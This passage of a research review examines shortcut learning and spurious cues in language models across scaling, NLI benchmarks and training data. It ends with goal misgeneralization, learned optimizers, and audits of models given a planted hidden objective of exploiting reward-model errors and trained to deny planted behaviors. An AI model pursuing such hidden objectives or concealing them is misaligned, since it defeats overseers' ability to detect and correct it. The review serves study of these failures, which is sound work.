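But pretraining can also make complicated biases easier to use, and a model's reliance on a cue depends on how easy the cue is to extract relative to the features the task is meant to test. Extractability therefore doesn't predict whether reliance on a cue rises or falls with size. A larger model might rely on a cue less because the task has become easier for it, or more because it can now detect the cue. An easy cue can also keep a model from using a harder one, so a model with a strong cue available may gain little from learning many weak ones.

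### The claim about ever smaller correlations

Schwartz and Stanovsky are more definite, writing that "increasingly-powerful models keep exploiting ever-smaller spurious correlations" and that this becomes more prominent as models grow. Their opinion paper has no experiment on model size. For the effect of size, they cite an early version of *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021).

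That study tested six language models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The models were all pretrained on the same data and ranged from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of DeepMind's Gopher. For each question, Hoffmann and colleagues computed the average log-probability the model gave to the words of each answer, and counted the highest-scoring answer as its choice. They then repeated this without showing the model the question. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest models.

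| Benchmark | Guessing | Answers only, 44M → 280B | With the question, 44M → 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 25.8% → 57.0% | 28.0% → 79.1% |
| PIQA (everyday tasks) | 50% | 60.2% → 73.2% | 62.6% → 80.5% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 48.5% → 50.8% | 51.3% → 71.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33% | 35.5% → 36.3% | 42.0% → 50.2% |

On HellaSwag and PIQA, larger models were much better at picking the right answer without seeing the question. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are also better at exploiting "potential surface cues" in these two benchmarks. On the other two benchmarks, the model with 280 billion parameters gained about as little from seeing only the answers as the one with 44 million.

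This is weak support for the claim. The study didn't measure how strong any cue was, so it can't show that larger models use weaker ones. As with other answers-only tests, some of the rise in scores could also come from knowledge, and the scores don't show what a model does when it is also given the question.

The models also had no fine-tuning, while Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with models fine-tuned on large datasets. They recommend using few or no training examples, so that models are exposed to fewer of a dataset's artifacts. Fine-tuning does seem to matter a great deal. When Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on HellaSwag, it scored 87% from the answers alone, 30 points more than Gopher, which has about 70 times as many parameters. But Qwen3-4B is a much newer model, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

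### What solved benchmarks can show

Schwartz and Stanovsky also cite the arms race between filtered datasets and larger models. Within a year or two, scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. If filtering had removed the easy cues, the newer models might have relied on subtler ones.

They might also have become better at the task. Both explanations predict a higher score, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. The newer models differed from the older ones in pretraining data and training methods as well as size.

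Hoffmann and colleagues provide a partial check by measuring accuracy with and without the question. On WinoGrande, accuracy with the question rose by about 20 points, while accuracy from the answers alone stayed near 50%. Cues in the answers alone can't explain that improvement, but it could come from cues that connect the answers to the rest of the sentence, such as a match between a positive word and the thing a monkey loved.

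From the smallest model to Gopher, accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 51 points with the question and 31 points without it. Cues don't necessarily account for 31 of the 51 points, because a model that has the question may get the same answers right by understanding it. Gopher scored 22 points higher with the question than without it, compared with 2 points for the smallest model. The larger model evidently made more use of the question, although it also did better without it.

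### Word overlap in BERT and RoBERTa

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared models of different sizes on HANS and PAWS, the challenge sets for word overlap. They fine-tuned each model five times on MNLI or Quora Question Pairs. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
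|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large (340 million) | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The two pretrained BERT models learned from the same 16 GB of text, so the nine-point difference between them on HANS probably comes from size. RoBERTa has the same architecture but learned from about ten times as much text, and it scored higher still. Longer fine-tuning helped about as much as a larger model. An earlier study reported 53.8% on HANS for BERT-base after the usual three or four passes through the data, while Tu and colleagues got 62.5% by allowing up to 20. Accuracy on MNLI stopped rising after about three passes.

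They traced the improvement to a few training examples. By their count, MNLI has 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. When they removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap, accuracy on HANS fell to near chance for most pretrained models. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

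So the larger models stopped using overlap because they were better at learning from rare exceptions, not just because of what they learned in pretraining. This fits the extractability experiments, in which a model needed fewer counterexamples when the real feature was easier to use.

On PAWS, neither size nor pretraining helped much. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because its sentences are harder, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. Even when trained directly on PAWS examples, models improved slowly and struggled to reach 90%, while on HANS they quickly reached 100%.

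### When larger models rely more on an obvious cue

A larger model can also do worse on the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied overparameterized models, which have more parameters than they need to fit every training example. The models had to tell whether a celebrity is blond in one dataset, where gender was the misleading cue, and tell water birds from land birds in the other, where the background was the misleading cue.

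They gave the rare combinations, such as blond men, more weight in training, and measured the error rate on whichever combination of label and cue a model handled worst. For the celebrities, this error rate rose from 25.6% with the smallest network to more than 60% with the largest ones, even though the average error fell. For the birds, the best small model had an error rate of 26.6%, and no overparameterized model got below 42.4%.

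Their explanation is that training favors the solution that requires the least memorization. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 examples, and the cue is wrong for 300 of them, while the real feature is noisy and wrong for 600. A large model can fit the data perfectly by using the cue and memorizing 300 exceptions, or by using the real feature and memorizing 600, so it tends to use the cue. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, which carry extra weight, so it does better by using the real feature.

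The effect depends on the data. In simulations, larger models did worse on the exceptions only if the cue held for most examples and was informative enough compared with the real feature. When exceptions were as common as other examples, larger models did better. Sagawa and colleagues also reversed the effect by discarding data until all combinations were equally common. Only 3.4% of the celebrity photos remained, but a large network trained on them had an error rate of 15.1% on its worst combination.

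Without the extra weight on rare combinations, models of every size did badly on them. This seems to conflict with the HANS results, where larger models did better after ordinary training. Pretraining may explain the difference by making the real feature less noisy for the model, although the bird experiment also used features from a pretrained network. The large models here still relied on an obvious cue rather than a weaker one.

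The relationship with size can change direction. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted the colors of some images so that inversion correlated with the label. They then measured how much more strongly a network's predictions correlated with inversion than the true labels did. This excess was largest for very small networks, fell as network size increased, and then rose again.

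Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks use inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can detect both the object and the inversion, and use the inversion to become more confident. Test accuracy kept rising with the depth and width of the network. A model can therefore get better at a task while a cue influences it more.

### Planted patterns in Llama models

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of modern language models in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted patterns. In one dataset about documents, the correct answers contained an unnecessary date. In another, the correct answer was always "no answer". In a set of math problems, the correct answers were between 1 and 5. Each pattern affected either 10% or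 90% of the training data.

They used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate the correct answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also use wrong answers, and teach the model to favor the correct ones. The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary test questions when the pattern affected 10% and 90% of the training data.

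| Pattern and method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No answer", SFT | 44.2 → 12.2 | 48.2 → 13.3 | 47.2 → 7.0 |
| "No answer", KTO | 28.2 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 6.9 | 34.1 → 31.2 |
| "No answer", DPO | 26.7 → 26.9 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 |
| Math answers from 1 to 5, SFT | 48.2 → 54.6 | 51.0 → 62.6 | 62.2 → 75.8 |
| Math answers from 1 to 5, KTO | 71.4 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 75.2 | 87.6 → 82.0 |
| Math answers from 1 to 5, DPO | 69.2 → 68.8 | 80.2 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 85.4 |
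| Unnecessary date, SFT | 40.1 → 40.8 | 42.8 → 43.4 | 36.9 → 42.8 |

The training method mattered more than model size. With "no answer", the largest model lost the most accuracy under SFT, while under KTO the 8-billion-parameter model lost far more than the other two. Shuieh and colleagues write that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. They trained only one model for each combination of size, method, pattern and percentage, so chance could explain some of the differences.

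Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model learned the pattern. A model that adds a date to every answer may still answer correctly. In the math problems, SFT models did better when more of the training data had the pattern, which would be strange if low accuracy were mainly a sign of relying on it.

### How close these studies come to showing a switch

To show that larger models switch cues, a study would need to meet four conditions: models of every size have the same training data, larger models rely less on a known cue, they rely more on another cue, and the study tests each cue with edits that change it without changing the right answer. The table uses the first three conditions to compare the studies that varied model size.

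| Study | Same data at every size | Known cue, as size increases | Second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | yes | reliance not measured | not measured |
| Tu and colleagues | yes, within BERT | less reliance on HANS, unclear on PAWS | not measured |
| Sagawa and colleagues | yes | more reliance, with extra weight on exceptions | not measured |
| Hall and colleagues | yes | less influence, then more | not measured |
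| Shuieh and colleagues | in fine-tuning; the 3B model is from a later Llama release | no clear trend | not measured |

None of these studies meets the third condition, because none tracked a second cue as the first became less important. None meets the fourth either, because that condition requires editing both cues. The simulations by Sagawa and colleagues come closest for a single cue, because their groups differ only in whether the cue agrees with the label.

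## Are current large language models misled by several weak cues at once?

A model that is mostly unaffected by a single cue may still be misled when several cues point to the same wrong answer. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NLI pairs in which three or five cues all favor entailment. Every model scored much lower with five cues than with three, even when it could reason before answering. But much of the drop may come from one of the cues, a stereotype about men's jobs, rather than from the number of cues.

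### Five cues for entailment

Sun and colleagues first looked for cues that still affect GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. For most cues, they picked 3,000 MNLI pairs that contain the cue, split equally among the three labels. They built the occupation pairs separately, following an earlier study of gender bias. They argue that a model that ignored the cue should predict each label about a third of the time. The table gives GPT-5.1's predictions in percent.

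| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise | 39.4 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| A speculative word, such as "might" | 39.5 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
| Very similar meaning, by an automatic score | 40.7 | 24.0 | 35.2 |
| Word overlap above 80% | 43.1 | 21.4 | 35.4 |
| A man in the hypothesis, a mostly male job in the premise | 58.9 | 6.3 | 34.8 |

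The automatic method of Du and colleagues had already found the speculative words and the similarity of meaning as cues. The first four cues shift GPT-5.1 toward entailment by only 6 to 10 points, and some of that shift may occur because GPT-5.1 chooses "neutral" too rarely on MNLI pairs in general. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with pairs that lack the cues. Overlap probably has some effect, because pairs with very *low* overlap shifted the model toward neutral (37.2%).

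GPT-5.1 did much worse on the pairs with the occupation cue. A third of these pairs were neutral, but the model answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, so it missed at least 81% of the neutral ones.

To combine the cues, Sun and colleagues filled templates with a unisex name, one of 87 mostly male occupations, a speculative word and a pair of verb phrases. GPT-4o wrote the verb phrases, and three of the researchers checked them. A program then discarded any pair that lacked one of the cues, which left 6,000 pairs, 2,000 for each label.

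In one entailed pair, the premise is that Morgan is a plumber who builds furniture from recycled wood to decorate the home and save costs. The hypothesis is "He might build furniture to decorate the home and save costs." In a neutral pair, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the city every day to record its architecture and roads. The hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features."

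The second pair is neutral only because the premise never calls Alex "he". Constables can be women, so Sun and colleagues argue that the premise doesn't establish that a man patrols the city. All the neutral pairs work this way, and they reuse the verb phrases from the entailed pairs.

A second set of 6,000 pairs contains a random three of the five cues in each pair.

### Scores with and without reasoning

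The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labeled correctly.

| Model | Three cues, no reasoning | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, no reasoning | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings a fairly small improvement that doesn't justify the extra computing time. This is true of the five-cue results, where the gains are between 0.6 and 2.3 points. With three cues, though, reasoning cut GPT-5.1's error rate from 29.3% to 12.1%. Qwen3's three-cue gain is uncertain, either 3 or 12 points, because the paper lists its score without reasoning as 68.6% in one table and 59.1% in another.

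Larger models did better overall. Without reasoning or solved examples, Llama 3.1-8B scored 34.2% with five cues, Gemma 3-27B scored 46.7% and Qwen3-235B scored 53.2%. Answering "entailment" every time would score 33.3%. However, Gemma's 71.8% with three cues beats either figure for Qwen3, and these models differ in much more than size. Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the five-cue pairs, the larger ones gave entailment a slightly lower average probability.

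Adding three solved MNLI examples to the prompt, one per label, raised Gemma's five-cue score from 46.7% to 59.6%. That is a much bigger gain than reasoning gave any model on those pairs. Du and colleagues' method, the best debiasing method without solved examples, raised the score to 52.2%.

### One pronoun or five cues?

A model that missed every neutral pair and got everything else right would score 66.7% on the five-cue set, and all the models scored below that. If GPT-5.1 with reasoning missed every neutral pair, its score of 57.1% would mean it got 86% of the other pairs right. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure would be 95%. The real breakdown may differ, and Sun and colleagues found high error rates on both contradictions and neutral pairs, but the neutral pairs alone could account for most of the errors.

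It is debatable whether "entailment" is a mistake on those pairs. Most people who read about Alex the constable and then read that "he" probably patrols the city would take "he" to be Alex. In SNLI and MNLI, the hypothesis is also meant to describe the same situation as the premise, so the task's usual convention encourages this reading. The prompt doesn't tell the models how strict to be, and Sun and colleagues report no human accuracy on the finished pairs.

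Some of the contradictions are debatable too. In one, a trader says he will organize holiday meals only if 30 food boxes arrive by a deadline, and the warehouse receives 11. The hypothesis is that he perhaps organized the meals after delivering 30 boxes by the deadline. He could have delivered boxes somewhere other than the warehouse, so a careful reader might well answer "neutral".

GPT-5.1 seems to use the job stereotype as well as the pronoun. When the premise had a mostly female job and the hypothesis had a man, it predicted contradiction 57.7% of the time and entailment 36.0%. The job wouldn't have mattered if GPT-5.1 had just assumed that both sentences were about the same person. However, Sun and colleagues' example of this cue is a poor one, because its premise says that a nanny makes a face "as she sits", which already reveals that the nanny is a woman.

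The larger problem is that the two sets differ in more than the number of cues. The occupation cue is by far the strongest of the five for GPT-5.1, and if every combination of three cues is equally common, it appears in 60% of the three-cue pairs but in all of the five-cue pairs. To test whether the cues add up, as independent weak cues should in theory, researchers would have to vary the other four while always including or always omitting the occupation cue.

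Sun and colleagues also tested cues that suggest different labels, this time using real SNLI pairs. Gemma scored 73.6% when the sentences had similar meanings (a cue for entailment), 71.5% when they had low word overlap (a cue for neutral) and 74.3% when they had both. Llama scored 64.9%, 61.2% and 65.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that opposite cues partly cancel out. But each model scored less than a point higher with both cues than with the similarity cue alone, a difference that could be chance even with 6,000 pairs in each set.

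All five cues were already known when Sun and colleagues built the benchmark, so it can test how models handle combinations of known biases, but not whether they rely on unknown ones.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Some cues are in a sentence's grammar and don't depend on any particular word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models link a sentence's sequence of parts of speech to a subject area. It reports that a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence.

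To isolate this cue, they wrote training sentences from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. They gave different kinds of facts different sentence structures but kept the wording neutral. For example, one sentence says that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country, a phrase that doesn't indicate that the topic is geography. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, on 21,606 examples.

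Each cell in the table shows two percentages of correct answers. The first is for test sentences with the structure that the model had seen for that kind of fact, and the second is for test sentences with a structure from another area.

| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
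| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

The models lost 41 to 54 points when the training words appeared in a structure borrowed from another area, and the largest model lost the most. The 13-billion-parameter model handled paraphrases much better than the smallest one, but only when the paraphrases stayed within the subject area.

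The models needed a sentence to make some sense as well as have the right structure, since random words with the right parts of speech reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%. Relying on structure was also partly reasonable, because the neutral wording left it unclear whether a question about a person asked for a birthplace or an occupation, and structure was often the best clue to its meaning. Shaib and colleagues planted a very consistent link between structure and subject, so their experiment shows that models can learn a complex cue but doesn't show whether they can learn a weak one.

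Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using prompts from FlanV2, a large collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions. They counted a phrasing as familiar to a model if the model had answered correctly with it. They then replaced words with synonyms and compared familiar phrasings with the rest.

| Model | Sentiment of tweets, familiar → other | E-SNLI, familiar → other |
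|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 61 → 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 53 → 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 44 → 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 84 → 81 |

E-SNLI is SNLI with written explanations. These results are much weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. A model that is sensitive to phrasing for any reason will do better on near copies of phrasings that have already worked, so the gaps don't show that it links structure to subject. Some of the scores may also come from very few prompts, since GPT-4o mini's four scores for familiar phrasings on the tweets are all multiples of one eighth and its scores for the other phrasings are all multiples of one ninth.

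Shaib and colleagues call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models.

### Searching for unlisted cues

Researchers have also begun to search prompted models for cues without starting from a list. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions:

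1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes a feature and one that removes it.
3. A statistical test compares how often the decision flips in each direction. If the feature doesn't matter, the two numbers should be about equal.
4. Another check discards the feature if the tested model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped decisions.

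Tests on seven models from 2025 found several cues that earlier manual studies hadn't covered, including Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. QwQ-32B accepted job applicants 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés showed better Spanish. The other six models mentioned Spanish in their reasoning too often for it to count as an unstated bias. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, or about 93 more approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion.

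These are good examples of weak effects that a test for a named bias would miss. But some are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the biases Arcuschin and colleagues detected. Some of the cues may also be legitimate, since Spanish, for example, is useful in many jobs. And the researchers changed one feature at a time, so their results don't show what happens when several of these cues favor the same applicant.

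Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for prompts that make a model do something at the wrong time, such as contradicting a user who is right. (Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a model into an assistant.) Their program combines up to five prompt features, such as tone and topic, and has a language model write a prompt with those features. Another model scores how badly the tested model's answer goes wrong, and the program gives features from the worst cases more weight in the next round.

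When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. About half of the 75 prompts that the search produced for Haiku 4.5 led it to wrongly contradict the user, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the search keeps the prompts that work best.

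Murray and colleagues then traced some of these failures in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all its post-training data. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a formally worded question about language with computer code. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the post-training data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset.

In another dataset, 23% of the math problems contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math datasets. About 65% of the answers in that dataset used a Python library called sympy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The model can't run the code, so it sometimes made up the output. This change in behavior is direct evidence that the model uses a cue nobody meant to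 teach it.

### Why the source is hard to trace

If BERT starts answering "entailment" for sentence pairs with high word overlap after fine-tuning on MNLI, then MNLI is the likely source of the bias. But a prompted model may have had no separate NLI training. Sun and colleagues suggest that language models learned the overlap cue from datasets in which it predicts entailment, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-5.1 was trained on. The link between plumbers and men occurs in ordinary text, so a model could learn it without seeing an NLI example.

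Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, studied a cue that models seem to follow even before fine-tuning on NLI data. In four NLI datasets, verbs in entailed hypotheses are on average more common in English than verbs in their premises, though the difference in MNLI is only about 5%. They divided another dataset into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that go against it. The table gives AUC, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing.

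| Model | Prompted only: fits → goes against | Fine-tuned on entailment data: fits → goes against |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 57.2 | 83.6 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3-8B | 74.0 → 61.7 | 85.2 → 62.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | 84.3 → 70.6 | 85.3 → 69.7 |

A gap of 8 to 14 points existed before fine-tuning, which widened it. The gap doesn't shrink with size in the prompted Llama models, although the larger model is much better on both kinds of pairs. Some of the gap may come from harder examples. The cue is also partly real evidence, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones and a specific statement often entails a general one. For example, someone who whispers to a friend also talks to that friend.

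Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction data on cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They then measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" over one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

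Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.104, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for no grouping, so pretraining mattered more, but neither grouping was strong. These biases are also broader than a reaction to the word "to" in a hypothesis, so an NLI cue might behave differently.

Post-training can create narrow cues, as Tülu 3 shows. About 250 of its training questions ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers deny the claim. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such false denials became rarer when Murray and colleagues trained models without these examples or added examples about true inventions. Removing the rest of the dataset that the questions came from, which teaches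 the model to push back against users, also reduced false denials. A single behavior can therefore depend on several parts of the training data.

Instruction data can also contain NLI examples under another name. FlanV2 includes E-SNLI, and OLMo 2 was trained on both, so a model that seems to have only been prompted to do NLI, not trained on it, may have learned from SNLI's hypotheses.

Reward-based training is another possible source. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five good reward models and found that known biases, such as length bias, persist. They also discovered new biases, some toward the styles of particular language models and others based on the order of answers. Ravuru and Srivastava applied *UNMASK* to a human preference benchmark and again found mostly structural patterns, such as length and the number of list items.

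Reading the training data may not show whether several weak cues are misleading a model either. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behavior on unrelated topics. The search produced thousands of these datasets for eight target behaviors.

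## Do undetected shortcuts tell us anything about hidden goals in AI systems?

A model can score well on MNLI by judging whether the premise entails the hypothesis, but it can also score fairly well by checking how many words the two share. MNLI's test data barely distinguish these two methods, but HANS does. Some AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem in systems that take actions. Training may reward the goal the developers intended, but a system could earn the same reward by pursuing a different goal, and the difference would appear only in new conditions.

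*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) makes this comparison when it calls a spurious correlation that breaks in a new environment "a direct trigger of inner alignment failure". Inner alignment means that the objective a system has learned matches the one developers trained it on. The paper's example is a driving assistant trained where traffic jams occur only in the daytime. It learns to link light with congestion and then fails at night. But the assistant only mispredicts traffic and still heads for the right destination, so the example is closer to an ordinary shortcut than to a wrong goal.

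### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin.

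In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

The coin did influence the agent, which missed it less often than a policy that ignored it would have. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent did much better, and more such levels helped further. Rare counterexamples similarly improved performance on HANS.

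They were less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents with regions of different sizes. The agents still headed for the corner unless the region they had trained with was quite large.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with or without a coin. The two parts of the system had learned different proxies, so it would be misleading to say that the system had one wrong hidden goal.

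### What counts as a wrong goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in a way that also covers systems trained without rewards. It occurs if, in a new setting, a model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal but its behavior fits some other goal instead. A model counts as capable of a task if developers could tune it to do the task well faster than they could train a model from scratch. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

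In one of their examples, an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order and learns in training to follow a partner that does so. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalized repeatedly. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of its goal.

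Another example looks much like a dataset bias. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten solved arithmetic problems. Each problem had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When they asked Gopher for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe the wrong goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer.

By this definition, BERT's word-overlap shortcut might count as goal misgeneralization. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT's answers on HANS mostly fit the "goal" of labeling overlap as entailment, and models that train on HANS pairs quickly reach 100% accuracy. But the analogy holds partly because the definition is broad, and calling the shortcut a goal doesn't help predict anything new about BERT.

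*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) covers a narrower case, in which training produces an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The programmers never specify this objective directly. It is whatever worked in training, so it may be a proxy goal that matched the intended goal during training but diverges from it elsewhere.

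Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The table compares this case with the other two.

| Task | Intended rule | Another rule that fits the training data | Conditions that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | judge entailment | treat shared words as entailment | shared words without entailment |
| CoinRun | get the coin | go right | a coin somewhere else |
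| Mazes with red doors | reach a door | reach something red | blue doors and other red objects |

### What a classifier's shortcut lacks

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system can reliably produce an outcome without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. They add that neural networks that classify images generally aren't optimizers either. The same is presumably true of BERT when it labels sentence pairs. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate the internal search that would make a system an optimizer.

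The difference between a shortcut and a goal affects whether a behavior persists when the situation changes. The overlap rule has no effect on BERT's answer to a pair without overlap, and BERT can't make the next pair overlap more. But a planning system whose proxy goal is to reach red objects might look for another route or a key if a gate blocks the way. So a goal can explain many different actions, including some that never occurred in training.

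Greater ability may also affect shortcuts and hidden goals differently. On HANS, larger pretrained models made fewer errors because they learned more from rare exceptions to the shortcut. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. A better model of the world should reduce incompetent mistakes, but it also makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

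It can be hard to tell whether an AI system has a wrong goal or lacks ability, because a system that seems to have a wrong goal may just be following a wrong heuristic. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses an image classifier that treated rulers in photos as a sign that a tumor was malignant. The classifier could be said to pursue the wrong goal competently, but it is also bad at recognizing malignant tumors. Hadshar considered the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak because it came from demonstrations and concerned only behavior.

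### An audit for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a language model to test whether people could find it. The objective was to do whatever reward models wrongly score highly. They first trained the model on texts describing such scoring errors, for example a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. Afterwards, the model also exploited other errors described only in the texts.

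That last result is better evidence of something like a goal than any shortcut in NLI. We would not expect a model that had learned a separate habit for each error to exploit an error it had never practiced exploiting. However, the model may have been imitating the behavior the texts described.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the objective.

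The second group had only one team, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much access matters. The training data were also unusually helpful because they included texts about the errors the model had learned to exploit. If a model picked up a proxy goal by accident, its training data would probably not include such texts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and would not admit to it when asked directly. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

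The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little, although they had helped the teams in the earlier audit.

Success also depended heavily on the behavior. With chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. An average success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the investigator would find a behavior that nobody has thought to plant.

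### What planted objectives can't show

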